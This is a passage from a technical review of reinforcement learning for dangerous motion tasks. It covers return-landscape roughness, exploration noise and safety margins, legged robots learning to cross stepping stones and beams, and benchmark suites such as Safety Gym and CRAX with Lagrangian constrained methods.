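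G(b) = 20 − b if b ≥ 10, and −100 if b < 10

The return keeps rising as braking gets later, all the way to the boundary, so the slope at any safe value of b above 10 points toward later braking and doesn't reflect the drop beyond the boundary. If b is 10.03 and the next update lowers it by 0.05, the return drops from 9.97 to −100.

*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) describes how ending an episode when a simulated walking humanoid falls makes the return landscape discontinuous. These discontinuities are especially harmful to methods that calculate gradients through the simulator. Model-free algorithms still benefit from ending episodes early, because they waste less experience on robots that have already fallen.

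The landscape can be rough even without a boundary. Suppose an angle doubles at every step, the reward is its cosine, and the policy's only parameter θ sets the first angle. The return is then

G(θ) = cos θ + γ cos 2θ + γ² cos 4θ + …

When γ is 0.5 or more, this is a Weierstrass function, which is continuous but has no slope at any point. Zooming in always reveals more peaks and valleys, so such landscapes are called fractal, as in the title *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023). A real robot may not behave like this, but the example shows that a simple reward and a smooth policy do not guarantee a usable gradient.

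Some direct evidence of abrupt changes comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy another controller's actions. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports that when policies were evaluated at every training iteration within a short interval, their reward varied by more than 50% of the maximum, while the imitation error varied by less than 1% of its range. Good and bad policies lay very close together along the directions in which training was moving the weights. A policy's behaviour can therefore change greatly while its training error stays nearly flat, though the changes may not be the same size in reinforcement learning.

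Other evidence suggests the landscapes are much smoother. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares policy training with *trajectory optimisation*, which chooses the torque for every time step in advance. For four common simulated bodies, including a hopper and a humanoid, the policy landscapes had far fewer separate peaks. The return fell almost equally in all plotted directions around the best policy.

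This makes sense because a policy, unlike a fixed sequence of torques, can correct small errors as the body moves. It does not necessarily contradict the imitation-learning result. A plot centred on a successful policy can look smooth even if training passes through rougher regions, or if a few directions the plot omits lead to collapse.

One response is to look for policies that still work when their weights change. *Evolution strategies* are well suited to this, because they try many randomly altered copies of a network and move its weights towards the copies that perform well. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large a change to a policy's weights makes half of 64 altered copies fail the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on how failure was defined.

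The comparison includes only policies that had solved their task, so poor PPO policies do not explain the difference. However, it covered only classic control problems and small grid worlds, and did not test whether the same advantage would prevent falls or crashes in a harder motion task. A more basic precaution is to save earlier versions of the policy, test them and deploy the best one without further learning. This at least keeps a later update from ruining it.

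### Does randomness make a policy safer?

Exploration noise causes failures, but a policy can also learn from it to keep its distance from danger. The standard example is *cliff walking*, from Sutton and Barto's textbook. An agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff, losing 1 point per step and far more if it falls. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with probability ε it chooses at random.

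Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the cliff edge. Its target uses max Q(s′, a′), which assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state, so it ignores the risk of a later random step over the cliff. SARSA instead uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. Random falls therefore lower the values of squares near the edge, and SARSA learns a path further away.

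For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent chooses among four directions, so each step beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of randomly taking it over the edge. Over ten squares, the risk of falling is about 22%. If a fall loses 100 points, walking along the edge has an expected loss of about 22 points, while moving one row away adds only two steps. SARSA's detour is better as long as the randomness continues. If the agent stops acting randomly after training and nothing else disturbs it, Q-learning's path is equally safe and two steps shorter.

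SAC's entropy bonus can produce a similar detour. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) explains this by counting safe actions. A policy choosing among n actions has the highest entropy, ln n, when it chooses them all with equal probability. In an open square with four safe directions, the maximum is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Beside the cliff only three directions are safe, so a safe policy has an entropy of at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

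The entropy bonus therefore makes squares beside the cliff less attractive, and squares that lead to those squares also lose some value. In the grid-world experiments, raising the bonus's weight α moved the most likely path further from the cliff. The agent follows this path by taking the policy's most probable action in each state, which removes the training noise but keeps the wider margin.

The policy still needs a penalty for falling, because otherwise the fatal action counts as one more option. SAC's optimal policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes sampling from it completely safe. But Massiani and colleagues prove that when the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, always taking the most probable action is safe.

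Massiani and colleagues tested this with SAC on a pendulum. The reward was highest at a lean of 40°, which was further than the motor could hold the pole, and leaning beyond 90° incurred a penalty. Policies trained with a higher α kept the pole closer to upright. They also tolerated stronger disturbances to their actions, which had not been present in training, as did policies trained with a higher α for a one-legged hopper.

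The additional safety reduced performance. The hopper moved more slowly, and at high α some training runs produced a policy that stood still. What made the pendulum safer also lowered its reward.

A high α can also make the penalty ineffective, so the penalty has to grow with α. SAC's optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α). If a fatal action's value is 20 below that of a safe one, the policy chooses it about two billionths as often as the safe one when α is 1, 1.8% as often when α is 5, and 37% as often when α is 20.

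Andersson and Doherty's robot shows that noise and a collision penalty are not enough if the learner fails to find a good solution. The action-counting argument describes the optimal policy, so it does not guarantee safety during training. Massiani and colleagues' evidence for robustness is experimental, and they leave to future work a precise theory of how much disturbance a policy can withstand.

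Randomness can also smooth a rough return landscape, an effect called *mollification* (*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, 2024). In the doubling-angle example, suppose the first angle varies randomly around θ with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. Averaging over this noise leaves 99.5% of the cos θ term but only 0.6% of the cos 32θ term. The fine peaks almost disappear, so the average return has a slope that an algorithm can follow.

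In the cart example, smoothing can add a safety margin. If the braking point varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 cm, some attempts go over the edge even when the average braking point is still more than 10 m from it. These falls lower the average return from braking later. With the rewards above, the best average braking point is about 10.35 m from the edge, so the cart stops 35 cm short of the edge once the noise is removed. With noise of only 1 cm during training, the best margin would be about 4 cm.

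Now suppose the cart earns a point only for stopping within 10 cm of the edge. With the same 10 cm of noise, a cart that aims for the middle of this strip succeeds 38% of the time and goes over the edge 31% of the time. If it loses 100 points for each fall, it scores higher on average by stopping so far back that it almost never succeeds. The cart therefore learns to avoid the task because of the same noise that led it to keep a useful margin in the earlier version.

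The number of acceptable actions explains the difference. A safe policy beside the cliff has at most ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 less entropy than one in an open square. If only a 2° range out of 360° is acceptable, as in the billiards examples, the reduction is ln 180 ≈ 5.2. The cliff-walking agent can reach the goal through squares with more safe actions, but SAC had no such alternative in billiards because every good shot required a narrow range of angles.

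Whether an algorithm should reduce randomness as training progresses depends on the task. Massiani and colleagues advise against routinely lowering α, which reduces randomness, when robustness matters, because the policy may lose its safety margin. But in billiards, a one-shot task, SCOOT had to reduce the spread of its actions to score reliably.

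## Can legged robots learn to cross beams, gaps and stepping stones?

To cross beams, gaps and stepping stones, which researchers call *sparse footholds*, a robot must place its feet precisely and avoid failure. One misplaced foot can end the run, whereas entering a hazard zone in a simulated walking task often only adds a cost. Ordinary training often fails on sparse footholds, but several groups have trained robots to cross them. They kept PPO as the main learning algorithm and changed the reward, the robot's information about the terrain, or the order in which it meets difficult ground.

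### How small risks add up

Suppose a robot places each foot safely 99% of the time, and its misses are independent. Its chance of taking 200 steps without a miss is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a robot has a 1% chance of missing each step, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps, so a short test course can make an unreliable robot look reliable. To complete 200 steps 90% of the time, the robot can miss only about once in 1,900 steps.

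Reaching that rate may take only a modest improvement in foot placement. If a small round foot has to land on a beam 10 cm wide, and its sideways error follows a normal distribution centred on the middle of the beam, a standard deviation of 1.9 cm gives 99% success per step, and 1.4 cm gives about one miss in 1,900 steps. Reducing the scatter by a quarter thus raises the chance of completing 200 steps from 13% to 90%. Conversely, slightly worse sensing can increase the scatter enough to make a seemingly reliable policy fail most 200-step crossings.

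In practice, missed steps tend to cluster, because a robot that lands badly is off balance for the next step. Some robots can catch themselves, though, so a miss does not always lead to a fall.

### Why blind robots fail at gaps

A *blind* controller senses only the robot's own body, such as its joint angles and tilt. This is often enough on stairs or rubble, where the ground still supports a foot that lands earlier or later than expected. A gap provides no support, and a blind robot detects it only after a foot has gone in.

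*Terrain-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-legged robot whose regular trot comes from a fixed program called a trajectory generator. A neural network trained with PPO adjusts the trot's rhythm and foot height and adds a correction to each of the 12 joint angles. The network receives the terrain height at 25 points around each foot, and the reward includes a penalty for stepping into a gap.

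They tested each policy in six directions, three times per direction, on a map that limited the distance to 5 m.

| Simulated terrain | Full method | Fixed-height generator | Without perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 4.98 m | 4.91 m | 4.95 m |
| Stairs | 4.95 m | 4.86 m | 4.96 m |
| Stepping stones | 4.95 m | 1.78 m | 1.54 m |
| Poles | 4.93 m | 1.92 m | 1.91 m |

Perception made almost no difference on blocks and stairs but a large one on stones and poles. A good result on stairs is therefore weak evidence that a controller can handle gaps.

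The fixed-height result is harder to interpret because that generator also lacked horizontal foot motion, which Shi and colleagues suspect was the main problem. They found that a policy in such a setting easily learns to walk forward on continuous ground and stop at gaps. A robot that stops safely also scores no higher on the distance measure than one that falls at the same place. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for stepping into gaps either.

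The real robot crossed gaps of up to 25.5 cm using the policy. A motion-capture system located the robot on a map prepared in advance, so the experiment tested the robot's movement but not its ability to see the terrain.

### Matching a speed or reaching a goal

Most walking policies receive a commanded velocity and earn reward for matching it. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARG*, use a typical formula:

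r = e^(−4·|v* − v|²)

where v* is the commanded velocity and v the actual one. If the command is 0.9 m/s, a robot that slows to 0.4 m/s to line up its feet gets 37% of the full reward for that step. One that leaps at 2 m/s gets less than 1%. Both changes of speed may be necessary on stepping stones, and the designer can't easily choose a suitable command in advance.

Zhang, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Locomotion on Risky Terrains*, therefore restated the task for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot of about 50 kg. Instead of following a speed, it had to reach a target before time ran out. The main reward is

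r = (c/T_r)·1/(1 + d²) during the last T_r seconds, and 0 before that

where d is the distance to the target and c a constant. In the main training task, the robot had 5 to 7 seconds to reach a target 1.5 to 4.9 m away. The reward for position came only in the last two seconds, so the robot could pause, leap or speed up on the way.

The drawback is that a robot that falls early never receives the main reward. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this through three changes to training:

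- They moved a robot to easier ground only if it got no closer to its target than random actions would. Otherwise it could keep practising at the same level.
- They added a *curiosity reward* for unfamiliar combinations of states and actions. One network learns to copy the output of a second, frozen network, and its error is large for combinations it has rarely seen.
- They used the robot's left-right and front-back symmetry to turn each recorded experience into four.

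The test terrain had ten levels. At the hardest, the stones were 20 cm wide and 81% of the area was empty. Once more than about 40% of the area was empty, policies trained to match a velocity succeeded less than 90% of the time, and their success rate fell rapidly as the terrain got harder. Policies trained to reach a goal did far better. Zhang and colleagues gave the velocity-trained policies the same curiosity reward and symmetry but their own curriculum, and tested them at 0.8 m/s, the speed that suited them best. The comparison is therefore good evidence that changing the specification itself helped.

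Of the three training changes, symmetry mattered most. Without it, the policy also did poorly on easy terrain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the robots got stuck on the hard levels and the network forgot how to handle the easy ones, much as policies can forget disasters they no longer experience.

### From a generalist to specialists

Even with these changes, policies trained from scratch on each of the most difficult courses did not learn to cross them in 10,000 iterations. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a *generalist* policy on scattered stones for 8,000 iterations, then fine-tuned a separate *specialist* for each terrain for another 1,000 to 3,000 iterations. Training the generalist alone took about 1.6 billion steps, with 4,096 simulated robots each taking 48 steps per iteration.

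The practice terrain also affected how the robot learned to walk. When Zhang and colleagues gradually narrowed a beam, the robot learned to crawl with its legs apart, which worked only on wide beams. They avoided this by starting with two rows of stones and slowly merging them into a single row.

On real stones 20 cm wide, the robot reached 2.7 m/s and completed eight of ten trials without a missed step. It missed a step in the other two but recovered. On beams of the same width, it reached 2.5 m/s and succeeded in all five trials. Five successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that succeeds only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all five trials.

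Motion capture and an exact map supplied the terrain information, so better perception played no part in this success. Zhang and colleagues warn that a 5 cm error in the robot's estimated position can make it fall. On a beam 10 cm wide, that error would put a foot aimed at the centre on the edge.

Later studies show that robots can also cross sparse footholds while following a commanded velocity. The robots in these studies generally move more slowly, and their training adds rewards for good foot placement, which guide them before they have completed a crossing. The goal-reaching formulation is therefore not required, though it may be best suited to fast leaps.

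### Practising missteps on flat ground

Humanoids are less stable than four-legged robots, and their long feet can rest partly on a stone and partly over a gap. *BeamDojo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a 1.32 m tall humanoid. Its *foothold reward* samples points across the sole of each foot in contact with the ground and subtracts a penalty for every point over a gap. Moving a foot slightly further onto a stone therefore improves the reward, even if the placement is still poor.

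Training has two stages. In the first, the robot walks on flat ground, but its terrain map shows stepping stones. If it steps where the map shows a gap, it receives a penalty and keeps walking. In the second stage, the gaps are real and a misstep ends the episode. The first stage gives the robot many more attempts at placing its feet, because it can continue practicing after an early mistake.

Wang and colleagues also changed PPO, which normally trains one value network, or *critic*, to predict the total reward. They trained one critic for ordinary walking rewards and another for the foothold reward, then put the two sets of advantages on a common scale before combining them. This prevents the frequent walking rewards from outweighing the rarer foothold reward.

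The table shows success rates in simulation on the hard versions of two terrains. Each figure is an average over three training runs with 100 episodes each.

| Training method | Stepping stones | Balance beams |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold reward only | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| PIM, an existing humanoid method, with the foothold reward | 46.7% | 33.0% |
| Full method without the flat-ground stage | 42.0% | 51.0% |
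| Full method without separate critics | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| Full method | 91.7% | 94.3% |

The foothold reward changes the task's objective, but on its own it barely helped at this difficulty. The full result required both the flat-ground stage and the separate critics. On medium stones, the foothold reward alone gave 48%, so the baseline had learned something that did not carry over to harder terrain.

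The gradual increase in difficulty also contributed. A policy trained only on hard terrain crossed 24% of hard stepping-stone courses, and one trained only on medium terrain crossed 2%. The full method succeeded 82% of the time in that comparison and 92% in the main one, so differences of a few percentage points between methods deserve little weight.

On the real G1, the full method succeeded in 16 of 20 trials: 4 of 5 on stones, 4 of 5 on beams, 3 of 5 on a series of separate crosswise beams, and all 5 on gaps. A laser scanner (LiDAR) on the robot supplied the terrain map. During training, Wang and colleagues shifted and rotated the simulated map and delayed its updates to imitate the scanner's errors. A policy trained without these simulated errors succeeded in only 5 of 20 trials.

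A small change to the commands had a similar effect. With continual corrections to its heading, the robot crossed the real stones in one of five trials, compared with four of five without them. The policy relied on corrections that were accurate in simulation but noisy on the real robot.

Performance still dropped sharply on stones 10 cm wide, about half the length of the robot's foot, and at step distances of 55 cm, roughly the length of its leg. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of balancing on a small surface and taking very long strides, which their reward does not adequately address.

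### What the controller needs to know

Dong and colleagues trained four-legged robots in a single stage, using PPO and a commanded velocity. Their policy receives a map of the ground around the robot, along with estimates of the body's velocity and of which feet are touching the ground. A separate network learns to make these estimates from recent movements, because the robot's ordinary sensors do not measure them directly.

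Policies with different inputs were tested in 50 simulated trials over gaps, stones and beams to see which information mattered. Policies without the terrain map or body velocity almost never succeeded. Robots that lacked the map moved quickly into obstacles or fell into gaps. One policy without body velocity tended to stop before the gaps, which is safer than falling but does not complete the task.

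Three additional rewards concerned the feet. One favoured keeping each foot in the air for longer, another penalised hitting a vertical surface, and the third penalised landing near an edge. In 20 trials per terrain on six terrains, using all three gave the highest success rate and using none gave the lowest. The penalty for hitting a vertical surface helped most, while the edge penalty had the smallest effect, perhaps partly because its weight was only 0.01, compared with 1 for the others.

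Dong and colleagues also compared the full method with ordinary PPO, which earned the lowest reward. But they attribute the full method's lead to its perception of the terrain, so this result does not show that PPO's learning rule itself is at fault.

Better perception also helped on the real robots. The system built its map with a single LiDAR and used the positions of the feet on the ground to reduce drift in the robot's estimated location. The robots crossed beams as narrow as 9 cm and gaps up to 65 cm wide, about 1.6 times the robot's length. These crossings show what the robots can do, but they don't measure how often the robots succeed.

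### Humanoids and quadrupeds in 2026

By 2026, humanoids could cross narrower beams using only onboard sensors. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain*, trained the G1 with PPO and a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what the robot will see and how its body will move after a sequence of actions. The policy receives the model's internal memory, which combines past observations and actions in a form useful for prediction. It doesn't use the model to search through possible actions.

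Averaged over three difficulty levels in simulation, this policy crossed 96.9% of stepping-stone courses, 96.0% of gaps and 92.1% of beams. A version of PPO with the same sensory inputs and rewards had a 0% success rate on all three but 89.9% on stairs. On the real robot, the full method succeeded in all ten trials on stepping stones and in nine of ten trials each on stairs, an 80 cm gap, and a beam 10 cm wide and 3 m long.

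The 0% figures need some caution because this setup seems fragile. The ordinary PPO policy could not cross even the easy beams, which were about 30 cm wide, while other researchers have used PPO without a world model on much narrower ones. Removing the policy's mixture-of-experts network also caused almost complete failure on all but the smallest gaps. The world model also gives the policy a memory of terrain that has left the camera's view, so some of its advantage may come from that memory rather than from prediction.

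*LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) made beam crossing harder by loading a four-legged Unitree Go2 unevenly. Carrying the load on one side, the robot crossed a 10 cm beam with 6 kg and a 15 cm beam with 9 kg. An uneven load changes how the body responds to each push of the legs, and the beam leaves little room for a corrective step. The policy therefore estimates changes in the body's mass, balance and resistance to rotation from its recent movements. In simulation, the robot succeeded more often with this estimate, but both the estimate and the policy showed errors under loads heavier than those in training.

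Ren and colleagues kept a commanded velocity of 0.5 to 0.7 m/s and gradually narrowed the Go2's beam from 3.2 m to 8 cm. ANYmal had learned to crawl when its beam narrowed gradually, but the Go2 received an extra reward for standing with its feet close together, which may have prevented it from crawling.

Their reward table lists a penalty of 200 for failure, but they multiply every term by the time step of 0.02 s, so a fall subtracts only 4 points. If each positive term has a maximum of 1 before weighting, the robot can earn 4 points in 1.1 s of perfect walking. A robot that falls also loses the reward it could have earned during the rest of the crossing.

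*MARCH* (Crismariu and Cosner, 2026) guides the policy with a simple physical model. A planner looks four steps ahead for safe footholds, and the G1 is rewarded for following the resulting motion. In simulation, this needed less training and gave smoother movement, but it did only about as well on stepping stones as a method without the physical model. The final policy's action distribution has two peaks, so it can choose one of two footholds instead of aiming between them. Crismariu and Cosner state that their reward does not guarantee stability or safety.

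A robot that knows where to step can still lose its balance. *Mind Your Steps* (2026) describes a humanoid policy that can't see the terrain but receives the position of each foothold. On ramps with steps 30 cm long, its success rate fell from 100% to 0% as the final rise increased from 5 to 35 cm, and every failure was a loss of balance.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *StairMaster*, trained a Go2 to climb stairs with gaps between the treads, where a leg can become trapped. The real robot climbed stairs as steep as 55° after training with simulated depth-camera noise.

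The table compares hardware tests with reported trial counts. The courses differ in length and difficulty, so the success rates can't be used to rank the methods.

| Study | Robot | Stones | Beams | Source of terrain information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ANYmal-D, four legs | 8/10, 20 cm wide | 5/5, 20 cm wide | motion capture and a known map |
| Wang and colleagues | G1 humanoid | 4/5, 20 cm wide | 4/5, 20 cm wide | onboard LiDAR |
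| Liu and colleagues | G1 humanoid | 10/10, 25 cm wide | 9/10, 10 cm wide | one onboard depth camera |

Ren and colleagues cite a small quadruped that crossed an even narrower beam, less than 6 cm wide. But it had an added reaction wheel, which spins to help the robot balance, and an external motion-capture system.

### Can reinforcement learning handle dangerous tasks?

These robots show that reinforcement learning can handle some dangerous motion tasks. Every study in the table trained its policy with PPO, and none imposed a separate limit on the cost or probability of failure. They discouraged falling through penalties and by ending episodes. Maximizing expected reward therefore worked once the designers had provided suitable rewards, information and practice.

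There is more support for the narrower claim that standard training does not reliably solve such tasks without this help. The near-zero baselines of Wang and Liu and their colleagues are consistent with this claim, as are Zhang and colleagues' failed attempts to train specialists from scratch. But researchers usually have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. Dong and colleagues succeeded with a single training stage, so PPO does not always need an elaborate curriculum. *PUMA* (2026) likewise describes training a quadruped for stones and gaps without pretraining.

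Walking on stones is also more forgiving than billiards, because the robot can correct a foot's path before it lands. In Ren and colleagues' gait, each foot is in the air for a fifth of a 0.6 s cycle, so at 50 decisions a second the policy can adjust each swing six times. A billiards policy cannot correct a shot after taking it, so success on beams does not show that PPO can learn to make one exact, irreversible action.

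These results also do not show that robots can learn such tasks safely, because the robots could fall in simulation without being damaged. In BeamDojo's first stage, missteps even provided useful practice.

The trained policies are still far from reliable enough for long routes. Wang and colleagues measured a 91.7% success rate on an 8 m course in simulation. If failures were independent, a robot with that success rate would have only a 42% chance of completing ten such courses in a row. Under the same assumption, Liu and colleagues' nine successes in ten on a 3 m beam would give about a 35% chance of crossing ten beams in a row.

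Rare failures are also hard to diagnose. Zhang and colleagues report that their robot sometimes stepped into empty space even though there was a usable foothold. They suspect a problem in the neural network's internal representation but did not establish the cause. Risk-averse training, which other researchers have tried on quadrupeds, might make such errors rarer, but engineers would still need to find out why they happen.

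## Which test suites contain dangerous motion tasks, and how do standard policies score?

Studies that trained robots to cross stepping stones each built their own courses, so their success rates can't be used to rank the methods. A *test suite* makes methods comparable by fixing the robots, tasks and scoring rules. The main suites for safe reinforcement learning give every task a reward and a separate cost, and policies trained on the reward alone usually exceed the cost limit. But in most of these tasks, a robot can break a rule without any lasting failure. A robot that drives through a forbidden zone is not damaged, and it still counts as safe if it does so rarely enough.

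### What the suites contain

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) because papers on safe learning had each used different environments and scoring methods. Its three robots are Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. They move to a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. Each combination of robot and task has two levels with unsafe elements, which makes 18 constrained tasks, and the layout changes at random in every episode.

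Costs come from hazards (flat circles that the robot can drive through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that the robot should not press. The cost is 1 for every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Every episode in the experiments lasted 1,000 steps, even when the robot hit something. Ray and colleagues designed the Doggo robot so that even random actions should not make it fall over.

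Later suites added other bodies. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe two suites from 2022 as narrow. They write that safe-control-gym has only very simple systems, such as a cart-pole and quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions, and that Bullet-Safety-Gym has more realistic robots but only navigation tasks. They were presenting a competing suite, so their description is not neutral. Safety-Gymnasium (2023), which Tomilin and colleagues call the most widely used suite for continuous control, has navigation tasks and sets speed limits for standard simulated walkers.

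GUARD supports 11 robots, including two arms, a drone and a humanoid. It adds *ghosts*, which move slowly towards the robot. Its obstacles are either *trespassable*, which means the robot can pass through them, or *untrespassable*, which means they block it. Its robots have some protection from falling. The two-legged walker's torso stays at a fixed height, and supporting forces balance the drone's weight when its controller does nothing.

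CRAX, by Tomilin and colleagues, extends Safety-Gymnasium's tasks and runs the simulation on a graphics processor.

| Suite | Robots and tasks | What adds cost | After a violation | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | point robot, car and four-legged robot; reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing a box | hazard zones, wrong buttons, contact with objects | the episode continues to step 1,000 | final return, final cost, cost per step over all of training |
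| GUARD | 11 robots; reaching goals, pushing a ball, chasing targets, defending an area | hazard zones and ghosts, in two or three dimensions | untrespassable obstacles block the robot | reward and cost |
| CRAX | eight robots; navigation, walking, reaching | hazards, speed, height, forbidden contact, leaving an area | the robot carries on, but a walking robot's fall ends the episode | final reward and cost, share of tasks within the limit |

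GUARD's conclusions are less detailed than those of the other two suites. All eight of its algorithms improved their reward during training, and the constrained ones had lower costs. Two methods that correct each action before the robot executes it reduced costs but gave up some reward. For several methods, costs varied more between training runs with ghosts than with fixed hazards.

### How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit

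The most common constrained methods in these suites are *Lagrangian methods*, which adjust the penalty weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, during training. After each batch of experience, they update it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(cost − d))

Here d is the cost limit, and the step size η determines how quickly λ reacts.

Suppose that a shortcut through a hazard gains a robot 2 points of reward but takes 5 unsafe steps. The penalty for those steps is 5λ, so λ has to exceed 0.4 to deter the robot. λ starts at 0, so the robot takes every shortcut and makes 65 unsafe steps per episode, when the limit is 25. If η is 0.001, λ rises by 0.04 per update and reaches 0.4 after ten updates. The robot then begins to take detours. If its unsafe steps drop to 5 per episode, λ falls by 0.02 per update until some shortcuts are worth taking again.

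The designer did not have to work out that 0.4 was the right penalty. But λ rises only after the robot has broken the limit, so the method does not prevent violations early in training. λ can also overshoot, because the policy takes time to respond to a new value. A variant called PPO-PID adjusts λ with a PID controller, a standard engineering method that uses the current violation, the accumulated violation and how fast the cost is changing.

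### The first comparison, in 2019

Ray and colleagues compared two unconstrained algorithms with three constrained ones on all 18 tasks. The unconstrained algorithms were PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older relative of PPO that limits more strictly how far each update can move the policy. The constrained algorithms were CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The cost limit was 25 per episode, or 2.5% of the steps.

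The table gives results relative to PPO, which scores 1 in each column. The cost column counts only cost above the limit.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 tasks | Cost above the limit, all 18 tasks | Return, Doggo's 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

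The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but also lost most of the return. Unlike them, CPO has a theoretical bound on how badly an update can violate the cost limit, but it still exceeded the limit on nearly all the tasks. Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in the approximations CPO needs in practice.

On Doggo, a four-legged robot, the unconstrained algorithms learned to walk, but the Lagrangian ones earned almost no reward. A robot that barely moves towards its goals can easily avoid most hazards, so its few safety violations are weak evidence that it could walk safely.

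These figures are mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand, ran each one three times per task, and trained for only 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. They warn that their settings do not get the best possible performance from each algorithm. However, their comparison established the format that most later work follows, including the limit of 25.

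They also proposed measuring safety during training by the *cost rate*, the total cost divided by the total number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means the average cost of a training episode was within the limit. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had about a quarter of ordinary PPO's cost rate. A weakness of the measure is that a run with wild swings in cost can score the same as a steady one.

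### Eight tasks in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues' simulator reached about a million steps per second on two of the three tasks they timed, and about 340,000 on the third. Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on the same hardware. The higher speed let them train every method for 500 million steps, with ten runs per task. They call a policy safe when its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25.

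Each task has three difficulty levels. The table shows the robots used in the main comparison and how each task changes from the easiest level to the hardest.

| Task | Robot | What adds cost | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | sphere | entering or hitting hazards | 12 hazards, none solid | 20 hazards, 8 of them solid |
| Circle | sphere | leaving the arena or entering hazards | no hazards | smaller arena, 2 hazards |
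| Push | sphere | entering or hitting hazards while pushing a block | the goal stays still | the goal moves |
| Velocity | humanoid | exceeding a speed limit | 1.41 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| Height | humanoid | raising its centre of mass above a limit | 1.30 m | 1.00 m |
| Lift | six-legged spider | putting restricted feet on the ground | 2 feet | 4 feet |
| Pathway | two-legged walker | stepping into hazard zones, or falling | up to 6 m between hazards | up to 2 m between hazards |
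| Reach | two-link arm | moving any part of the arm into a hazard | 4 hazards | 10 hazards |

The next table shows the share of the eight tasks on which each method was safe. The last column shows the number of task and level combinations, out of 24, in which the method had the highest reward of any safe method. P3O raises a penalty weight while the policy violates the limit and lowers it otherwise. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy while bounding the expected cost.

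| Method | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO, costs subtracted from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 of 24 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 of 24 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 of 24 |

PPO was trained without using the costs. Its high costs in the first row therefore show that reward and safety conflict in these tasks, but not that PPO is bad at avoiding danger when trained to do so. Its few successes are no more informative, because at level 1 it was safe only on *Height* and *Pathway*, where the limit was loose enough that no method ever exceeded it.

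PPO with costs subtracted from the reward is a fairer test of a standard policy, and it also did badly on the harder levels, partly because one penalty weight has to suit every task. Tomilin and colleagues used a weight of 1 throughout, which gave a cost of 1.0 on *Velocity* at level 1, far below the limit, but 150.8 on *Push*.

On *Push*, the average reward was only 26.9, so reward minus cost was about −124. A robot that stood still, clear of the hazards, would have scored about 0. Oddly, PPO learned the worse behaviour even though, on these figures, the penalty was large enough to make it a bad choice. A larger penalty weight might not have helped, since Andersson and Doherty's robot also kept colliding under a heavy penalty.

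### What the Lagrangian method gave up

PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was the only method to meet every limit on levels 2 and 3. At level 1 it failed one task, *Circle*, with a cost of 25.3. FOCOPS counted as unsafe on *Goal* with a cost of 25.1. Because exceeding a limit even slightly counts as a failure, differences of a few percentage points in the table mean little.

The differences in reward are much larger. On *Goal* at level 3, the Lagrangian method earned 7.0 and P3O earned 56.0, both within the limit. In the spider task at level 3, the spider has to walk with four of its six feet off the ground. All five methods that met the limit earned between 0.0 and 0.1, compared with 15.6 for unconstrained PPO. Each of these results counts towards its method's safety percentage, even though the spider hardly performed the task.

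A method that uses a Lagrange multiplier can earn much more reward when PPO is tuned differently. Tomilin and colleagues clipped PPO's updates fairly loosely, at 0.3. Tightening this to 0.1 raised the Lagrangian method's reward on *Push* at level 1 from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under 25. They had only three runs per setting, but PPO-PID and P3O improved by similar amounts, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. With the tighter setting, all three methods beat FOCOPS, which had been well ahead of them. The ranking in the main table therefore depends partly on ordinary PPO settings unrelated to safety.

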